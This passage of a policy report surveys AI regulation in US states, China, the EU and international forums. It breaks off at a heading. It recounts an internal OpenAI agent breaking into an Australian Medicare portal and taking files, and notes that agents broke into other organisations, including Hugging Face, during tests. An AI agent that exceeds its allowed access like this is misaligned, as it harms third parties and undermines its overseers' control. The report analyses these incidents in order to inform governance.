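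So far, state laws on frontier models differ less than the complaint about fifty different laws suggests. New York rewrote its statute to match California's, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet both deadlines. Both states can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Within California, SB 53 limits local differences by overriding any city or county rule on the same subject adopted after 2024. The complaint would become much stronger if a third or fourth state chose different definitions.

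State fines may be too small to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model, since it might regard $1 million as a reasonable price for ignoring a rule. The publicity of a lawsuit and the risk that employees will talk probably give the duties their force. A federal statute with larger fines and a right to test models would do more than either state can, and several of the companies now say they want a national law. It is unclear whether that law would set a minimum that states could add to or a ceiling that they could not exceed.

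### What the November elections change

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. Their committee chairs will then decide which bills get a hearing and will be able to compel companies to produce documents and witnesses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of their agenda.

A federal law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place now looks unlikely. A trade like the one in the Senate's September draft, with strong federal powers in return for preemption, seems more plausible. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to reach a final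 vote, so some Republicans would have to agree in any case.

The bills of 2025 and 2026 lapse when the 119th Congress ends, so Warner, Hawley, Obernolte and the other sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. New York's law will already be in force by then.

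## China's approval and monitoring of public AI services

In China, a company needs the government's approval before it offers most chatbots or image generators to the public. The checks cover the service and the content it produces, whereas the EU's duties apply to the model. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices online content and built the system partly from rules it had already written for social media.

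### Which services need approval

The Interim Measures require the security assessment and algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in AGORA's translation. They do not define the phrase, which comes from a CAC regulation on internet services. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project, shows that the regulation covers a list of services, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming, and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite the public to do something specific.

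A public chatbot is not on the list, but it fits the second group fairly easily because it can answer political questions for millions of people. Not every use fits, since someone who asks for a recipe is not expressing an opinion to anyone. Judging by the number of services that have gone through the process, the CAC seems to read the definition broadly.

A tool that a bank builds for its own staff is outside the Interim Measures altogether, because the public cannot use it.

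A downloadable model is harder to classify because a developer that only publishes the weights is not obviously providing a service. A company that runs those weights behind a public app or sells access through an API clearly provides one. Phone makers that install a model on their handsets also go through the approval process. But when someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, no company is providing a service for the CAC to supervise.

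### From application to register

Suppose a company has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot. It goes through four steps:

1. Security assessment: the company tests its training data, model and safeguards, or hires someone else to do it. Under the 2018 regulation, it sends a report to the local cyberspace office and the police before launch. Officials review the report, and can order a new assessment or inspect the company on site.
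2. Algorithm filing: the company describes its algorithm under separate rules that the CAC wrote for recommendation algorithms.
3. Service filing: the company applies through the local cyberspace office, and the CAC itself completes the filing.
4. Publication: the CAC puts the service on a public register. The company must then show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

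The third step is called *bei'an*, Chinese for filing something for the record. In practice it works as a licence, because companies wait for it before they launch.

A company that builds on someone else's filed model through an API only has to register with its local office. This leaves most of the testing to the company that controls the model, but the company using the API is still a provider and has its own duties to users.

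By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or features had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put the totals four months earlier at 988 and 598. Filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%, which suggests that growth is coming increasingly from companies that build on approved models.

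China's register includes many services that are not frontier AI, whereas Epoch AI's list had only 33 models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day, so it probably does not examine each one closely. It publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot work out how many applicants it rejects. Foreign developers are mostly absent from the Chinese market, but a completed filing for Apple's AI features now covers its tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

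### What the tests measure

The Interim Measures do not specify how to test a service. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, did so in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document known as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approval. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

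The standard, published in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by sex, age or health;
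- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation;
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The required results are precise:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
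| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
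| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company draws these questions from banks it writes itself and updates at least monthly. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The two refusal banks must contain at least 500 questions each.

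The requirement in the last row of the table stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other topics, so a model that refused all questions on those four topics would fail. But a company could give one topic the minimum of 20 questions out of 500, and a model that refused all 20 would refuse only about 4% of the total and could still pass.

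The 90% rule allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which seems lenient. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but it would be disastrous for working instructions for a nerve agent. The rule applies to the model's raw output, so filters may catch some of the failures later. The standard also suggests a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, updated weekly.

Such instructions would presumably count as prohibited content. But the standard does not require anyone to test whether a model can help make a weapon, break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. AISI's tests and Europe's code of practice focus on these abilities.

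The company also writes its own test questions, at least at first. Officials can look at its records, but weak questions could make an unsafe service look safe. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly. The standard does require a new internal assessment after each important update.

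### How developers monitor their users

Approval also commits a company to monitoring how people use the service. The 2018 regulation requires companies to assess how they verify users' real identities, how they keep logs of accounts, times of use, network addresses and device details, and how they help the police and state security bodies with investigations.

The testing standard also requires providers to monitor conversations by scanning users' inputs with keywords, classification software or similar tools. Providers must announce a daily limit on illegal or harmful inputs and suspend users who exceed it or keep submitting such inputs. They also need monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, but these staff don't necessarily read private conversations, since their listed duties include following policy changes and studying complaints.

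Suppose a user repeatedly asks a chatbot to write leaflets calling for the overthrow of the government. The software flags each request, and the model should refuse. After enough attempts, the company suspends the account. If the company concludes that the user is breaking the law, it must also report the case. A company that is unsure has a good reason to report, because the Interim Measures penalize providers that fail in their duties but mention no penalty for reporting too much.

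Users can stop a company from training on what they type, and the standard suggests putting this setting no more than four clicks away. Opting out of training does not stop the monitoring. Models that run on a phone must have a module that checks output and keeps safety logs, which the phone can upload when it is online. This extends monitoring to some models that run outside the developer's own computers, but it works only if the developer or phone maker controls the software.

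If the service produces illegal content, the provider has to stop and remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the problem. China's reporting duty is much broader than California's, which applies mainly to disasters and a few dangerous near misses. But it is about content, so it may not apply to a model that behaves dangerously without producing anything illegal.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-made content. They add a visible or audible notice to material that could mislead people, and embed hidden information about its origin in the file. Social media platforms check for the hidden information and tell users when content is, or appears to be, AI-made. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. These records also help the authorities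 trace the person who made a video.

Labelling was a major cause of enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI. An official can spot a missing label by looking at a video, which makes such cases far easier than a dispute over how a company tested its model.

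### Companions and agents

New rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants that do not offer this are exempt, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. Companions may not encourage self-harm, flatter users excessively or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. Guo (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that here too, providers must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

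These rules require providers to detect when a user is becoming too dependent on an AI companion and to remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that the companion is software. This monitoring is more personal than checking for banned words. Providers can only detect dependence by studying how often someone uses the service and what they say to it. The requirement may well protect lonely or vulnerable people, but it also makes companies judge their users' emotional state.

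The rules seem to have affected products quickly. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close their customised AI characters on the day the rules began (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Some users complained that they were losing long-term companions. Doubao gave "product adjustment" as its reason, and an industry observer interviewed by Ma and Zhang thought that weak commercial prospects may have contributed (2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Given the timing, the rules probably played some part in the closures. The CAC's filings for September and October included just one companion service.

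For agents, China has so far relied more on technical standards. In June 2026 it issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives each agent a digital identity (Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). This identity could help investigators find out whose agent entered a computer system, if the agent is part of the scheme, but it would not stop the agent from entering.

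Courts are also working out who is liable when an agent causes harm. The Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A provider is therefore liable for harm only if it was at fault. But the official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Good records from a security assessment would presumably help a company defend itself.

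### What China does about severe risks

Chinese officials increasingly address the dangers that worry Western frontier-AI researchers, but mostly in guidance. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. It included the extreme possibility that AI could become self-aware and escape human control, but read more like a declaration of principles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

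Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called it a significant evolution because it responded to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models, and considered effects on jobs. Carnegie found that the Communist Party's focus on the risks of information content had not changed.

The latest version came out on 14 September 2026. Specialist bodies, research institutes and companies helped TC260 write it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger. The preface also describes AI systems that have begun to improve themselves, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of this progress could go beyond human control. Appendices explain how to grade risks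 and manage agents.

This is surprisingly close to the language of frontier safety researchers. But the framework is guidance, and it calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". It does not require developers to test a model for self-improvement or to delay a release.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has more legal weight. It brought AI into that law for the first time, with an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This gives regulators a clearer basis for future rules, but the article does not itself set a compute threshold, require a safety framework or define a dangerous ability. China still has no binding rule specifically for frontier models. (The export controls it proposed in October 2026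 concern technology that leaves the country.)

The political leadership may want to go further. At the 2026 World AI Forum, President Xi Jinping called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, quotes him in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo is not a balanced survey of Chinese opinion.

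According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The second finding is probably more useful to regulators because it describes a weakness in existing models that the CAC's approval process is not designed to find.

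### Censorship or safety checks?

One view is that the whole system is censorship described in technical terms, and there is much to support it. The idea of "social mobilization" comes from rules about online speech, and DigiChina notes that the government's concept of cybersecurity includes the danger that people will organise through the internet. Political content is at the top of the risk list, and providers must monitor for it in both user inputs and model outputs. The state can also change what counts as illegal or harmful without changing the testing standard.

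But the standard covers more than political obedience. It requires at least 450 test questions on discrimination and 400 on the "socialist core values" group, which includes terrorism, violence and pornography. Companies must also protect personal data in training material, handle copyright complaints and let parents limit children's use. A Western regulator could adopt many of these rules without China's limits on speech.

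Unlike voluntary schemes, China's process requires a company to produce a report before launch, and officials can send it back. Britain's AISI cannot do that. China's system therefore seems to be a working check before release, though it mostly checks content.

The Interim Measures cover only AI services offered to the public, which limits their value against severe risks. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model broke into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the laboratory might have violated cybersecurity or criminal law, but it would not have skipped any step required by the Interim Measures.

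The CAC could close part of this gap without a new statute. It already has a standard, a filing process and the power to inspect companies, so it could ask the few applicants with very capable models for tests of cyber and biological abilities. TC260 took about 14 months to turn its first testing document into a published national standard, although tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to design than lists of forbidden content. Models that stay inside a company would need a separate rule.

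## Why voluntary commitments are giving way to law, and where they are not

China, the EU and several American states now have binding rules for AI developers, while Britain and the US federal government still rely mainly on promises. The general movement since 2024 has been towards law, but some of the new laws have weak penalties or none, and the EU has postponed part of its own. People who want binding rules usually argue as follows:

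1. A company keeps a voluntary commitment only while it suits the company.
2. Companies have broken some commitments and worded others too vaguely to break.
3. Without a duty to report, authorities learn about harm late.
4. A law can compel access and disclosure.
5. One country's law makes the next country's easier to pass.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

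About twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the deadline, counting a draft from xAI. xAI said it would revise the draft within three months but took six. Mistral AI was among those that missed the deadline. It has since signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk.

Twelve out of twenty is a fair result for a promise that nobody could enforce, and some frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of ability at which its framework required them. Companies therefore sometimes keep promises even when it doesn't suit them, although Anthropic wrote the framework itself and could have rewritten it.

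OpenAI's April 2025 framework is evidence that competition can weaken voluntary commitments. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, such as announcing the change and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, one careless company could lead another to relax its promise, which is much less likely when the same law applies to both.

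Vagueness has been a bigger problem than open defiance. Google released a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments but had set no deadline for reporting test results, so nobody can say whether Google broke them. California's SB 53 avoids this dispute by requiring large developers to publish a summary no later than the release.

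The commitments also did not cover accidents. Companies agreed to share some sensitive information with their home governments, but they did not promise to tell a foreign government if one of their models broke into its computers.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

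Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found that it could send instructions to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent took non-public files as well as public ones.

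The prime minister's office heard about the breach three months later. The delay had three parts:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Perhaps nobody. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, the agency that runs Medicare |

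Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

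The case supports the claim that authorities learn late, but a reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If Australia had had a rule like New York's, with 72 hours to report, and it had covered this breach, OpenAI's report would have been due on 15 August, assuming it discovered the breach on 12 August. That is 26 days before it wrote, but the breach would already have been 57 days old.

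OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to monitor agents while they work could have saved more time than any reporting deadline. A reporting duty alone might discourage companies from searching their old records, so the law would have to require those searches too.

The details of the rule also matter. New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which would probably not have covered the breach because nobody was hurt. Under the EU's rules, a developer reports to the AI Office, which would then have had to inform the Australian government.

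Some of the delay was Australia's fault. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They took several more days to confirm the problem and alert the rest of the government. A statute would normally name one office to receive such reports, which would have helped here.

### Duties with strong, weak and no penalties

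OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident to the EU shows that a legal duty does not guarantee disclosure, at least while the regulator cannot impose fines. Anyone who wants a law to compel disclosure therefore has to consider how to enforce it. South Korea and Japan have taken quite different approaches to enforcement.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company whose model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and prepare for safety incidents. The law also covers "high-impact" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical care, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation,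 and the ministry said it would not fine anyone for at least the first year.

Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties and is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can look into harmful cases and offer guidance, but the law does not let ministers order a company to change a model.

Only South Korea's law is binding in the ordinary sense, but the difference may be smaller in practice. A fine of $20,000 will not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. In both countries, a large developer would probably comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government. The Korean ministry's power to issue an order still matters, because ignoring a formal order is more public than declining advice.

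### How rules spread

Legislators copy each other. California, New York and South Korea have all adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's revoked executive order. California's wording probably also helped New York's governor and legislators agree on a law. But a legislature that copies an earlier law also copies its mistakes, such as a definition of "incident" that leaves out a break-in like the Medicare one.

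Passing an AI law in one place does not always help other places pass their own. Canada's Parliament was considering an AI bill when the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

Rules also spread when a company applies one country's standard everywhere. This is most likely for work that a developer does once per model, such as testing for dangerous abilities or protecting the weights. A company that does this work for the EU gains little by dropping it for Australia. Duties that concern users, such as labelling videos or reporting people to the police, are much easier to confine to one country.

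An incident can push a government toward legislation faster than another country's statute can. In December 2025 the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory AI guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws. After the Medicare breach it set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it now intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Legislators who respond to an incident risk writing rules too specific to it. For example, a law designed around breaches might do little about a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

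Treaties are the slowest route. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after about two years of negotiation. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Countries that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

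The convention binds countries, not companies, and each country can decide how to deal with its private sector. It sets no compute threshold and requires no tests for dangerous abilities. It exempts national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A test that ended inside a public health agency's computers might therefore fall within the convention, though a lawyer could argue that statistics files are not a human rights matter.

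### The EU's postponement

The EU has the most detailed AI law of any democracy, but it has delayed part of that law, which counts against the view that law is steadily replacing voluntary commitments. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act passed in 2026, moved the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission.

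These delays, of sixteen and twelve months, affect uses such as the biased hiring tool. An older applicant whom such software marks down has to wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's protection, although other laws against discrimination already apply. The Commission began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

The Commission had a practical reason, which was that the technical standards setting out how companies can comply with the Act were late. Uuk reports that the Commission is still accepting comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft form for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which some organisations will have to complete before they use a high-risk system. It would have been unfair to fine a hospital, for example, for not completing this form before it was available.

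But companies had also lobbied for less regulation, and a delay gives them another year to ask for weaker rules. The Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers seem worried about this. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, their joint statement of 16 November, recommends that the EU avoid compromising its existing legislation and stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures". It also recommends letting low-risk uses develop faster and requiring stronger testing of systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

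### The other arguments against binding law

The US government prefers voluntary accords, mainly because companies can agree to them quickly and they do not slow American developers. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US was also rejecting any push to regulate AI at the United Nations, while 20 countries called for stronger oversight. Most leading developers are American, so other countries can usually apply their laws to them only when they sell a product or cause harm abroad.

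European leaders hope this will change now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is renewing its push for a global pact. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, thinks Congress offers a chance to discuss one, but expects it to take time.

Fear of losing to China makes it easier to defend light regulation of AI in the United States. If one country slows its developers and another does not, the second may gain an economic and military advantage while no one becomes safer. This is a serious argument against a long pause or a strict licence in one country alone, but a much weaker one against all binding rules, because China already requires a security assessment before most public chatbots launch.

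The same reasoning supports domestic law, because a legislature can make all rival companies wait for safety tests. Nobody can impose such a rule on the United States and China, so they would have to agree to it. Fear of China is therefore a reason both to seek an agreement and to delay domestic law until there is one.

Another objection is that statutes become outdated too quickly, as the AI Act's unchanged compute threshold suggests. The European advisers agree that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice" and want regulation to evolve with the technology.

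Detailed statutes become outdated, so legislators usually put broad duties in the statute and leave the details to standards, codes or a regulator, so that they can be updated more easily. But the duties may not work until somebody has filled in those details. The EU took this approach for high-risk systems and then had to wait for the standards. A sensible compromise is to apply simple duties, such as reporting a break-in, at once and more technical ones later.

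Voluntary commitments also become outdated. The companies that signed in Seoul were thinking mostly about how people might misuse a dangerous model or how a future model might escape control. Two years later, agents were breaking into real organisations during tests, and the commitments still included no promise to report these break-ins. The companies could have added one quickly, but nothing required them to.

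### Proposals for international rules

By early December 2026, governments were discussing at least five new international arrangements, none of which is binding yet. The older Council of Europe convention is the only agreement covered here that was designed to create legal duties.

| Arrangement | Who is behind it | Would it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | No. It is a joint political promise. |
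| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | No. It is a request to companies, governments and the UN. |
| UN framework | The UN Secretary-General | Only if countries turn it into a treaty or national laws |
| Technology Stability Board | Canada | Probably not directly. Countries would have to adopt its standards. |
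| Manchester Compact | Britain, for its 2027 presidency of the G20 | No, unless countries then legislate |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Council of Europe members and others | Yes, the countries that ratify it, once it is in force |

The Paris Call is the only one of the new texts that developers have signed. The signatories, listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), include France, Britain, Canada and Japan, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Hugging Face signed too, four months after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. (Early reports counted six countries and ten companies.)

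The most strongly worded commitment is to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little in France, where the AI Act already binds developers, or in Britain, where no statute lets an authority set such standards for frontier models. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to decline.

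A more specific promise is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover an agent like the one that broke into Medicare, if somebody noticed what it was doing. The text is weaker on incidents, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This criticism seems fair, because the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

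Finland and Norway had started a broader appeal in September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from countries including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Australia ask for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The word "mandatory" is misleading, because they ask companies to include such tests in their own safety protocols. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify that developers follow them, and bring countries together when a model crosses a dangerous level of ability. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

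Canada has a similar idea, which it calls a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired after the 2008 financial crisis. The FSB has no legal power over banks. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards there and apply them under their own laws. An AI version could work the same way in the EU, which has a regulator and a statute, but less well in a country where no authority can make developers comply.

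Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an AI safety organisation with other G7 countries by September (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he was still calling for somebody to set up a global board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Carney had met President Xi Jinping in November and proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. In its account of the meeting, Canada said the two countries would cooperate more closely but gave no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

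The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set the clearest deadline on 23 November, when he asked countries at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

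A year is probably enough for a declaration but very short for a treaty. The UN General Assembly can recommend rules to its members, but it cannot impose them on AI companies. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Countries also want different things from a deal. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of AI chips as well as human control of frontier models. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Many governments would have little reason to spend time on a framework that only monitored a few rich companies.

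Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek common principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks, EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports.

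The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block or weaken an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, internal disagreements and a tight timetable among the obstacles. A coalition could move faster without the two countries, but most leading developers are based in them.

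Britain has also decided to put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids passing rules that other countries later contradict. But if the G20 talks take a long time, British ministers will still have no right to demand a model for testing, even though they could ask Parliament for that power without an international agreement.

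## One model released under three sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company has annual revenue of $2 billion and an office in New York, and has signed the EU's code of practice. In February 2027 it starts training a model. The training takes 90 days and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company then uses the model internally for three months, offers it worldwide in August and updates it in October. In December it discovers that an agent running on the model has broken into a German company's computers.

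The example uses the laws as they stood in early December 2026, including New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. It leaves out anything Congress might pass in the meantime. The model exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk by a factor of 30 and the American thresholds by a factor of three. The largest fine would be about $60 million in the EU, or 3% of the company's turnover, and $1 million per violation in California.

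### Why foreign laws apply

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model to Europeans through an API, an app or a download counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free.

A model can also reach the EU through a customer. Suppose the company licenses its model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats the original developer as the model's provider in the EU, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use there. If the developer has done so, the Canadian firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

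EU product law often makes importers and distributors responsible too. But Freshfields, a law firm, notes that under the AI Act these roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. If a foreign developer ignores the Commission, there may be no European importer to pursue, so the developer's authorised representative matters more.

The company must appoint this representative in writing before it offers the model in the EU. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative checks that the company has met its duties, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answers the AI Office's questions. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the company. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU already uses the same arrangement in its rules on data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

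The representative must also resign if it has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. An outside law firm might well do this to protect itself. However, Article 54 does not seem to stop the company from appointing its own Irish subsidiary, which would be much less likely to report its parent.

In the United States, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to Californian developers, so it may apply to companies elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The New York law applies from February if engineers in the company's New York office help train the model, and otherwise from August, when New Yorkers can use it.

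China's Interim Measures also cover services that companies offer to the public in China from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures against it, which usually means blocking it. China would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets there. A company that does not offer its service in China, and refuses sign-ups from there, has a good argument that the Measures do not apply, even if a few people there still gain access.

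### Training and internal use

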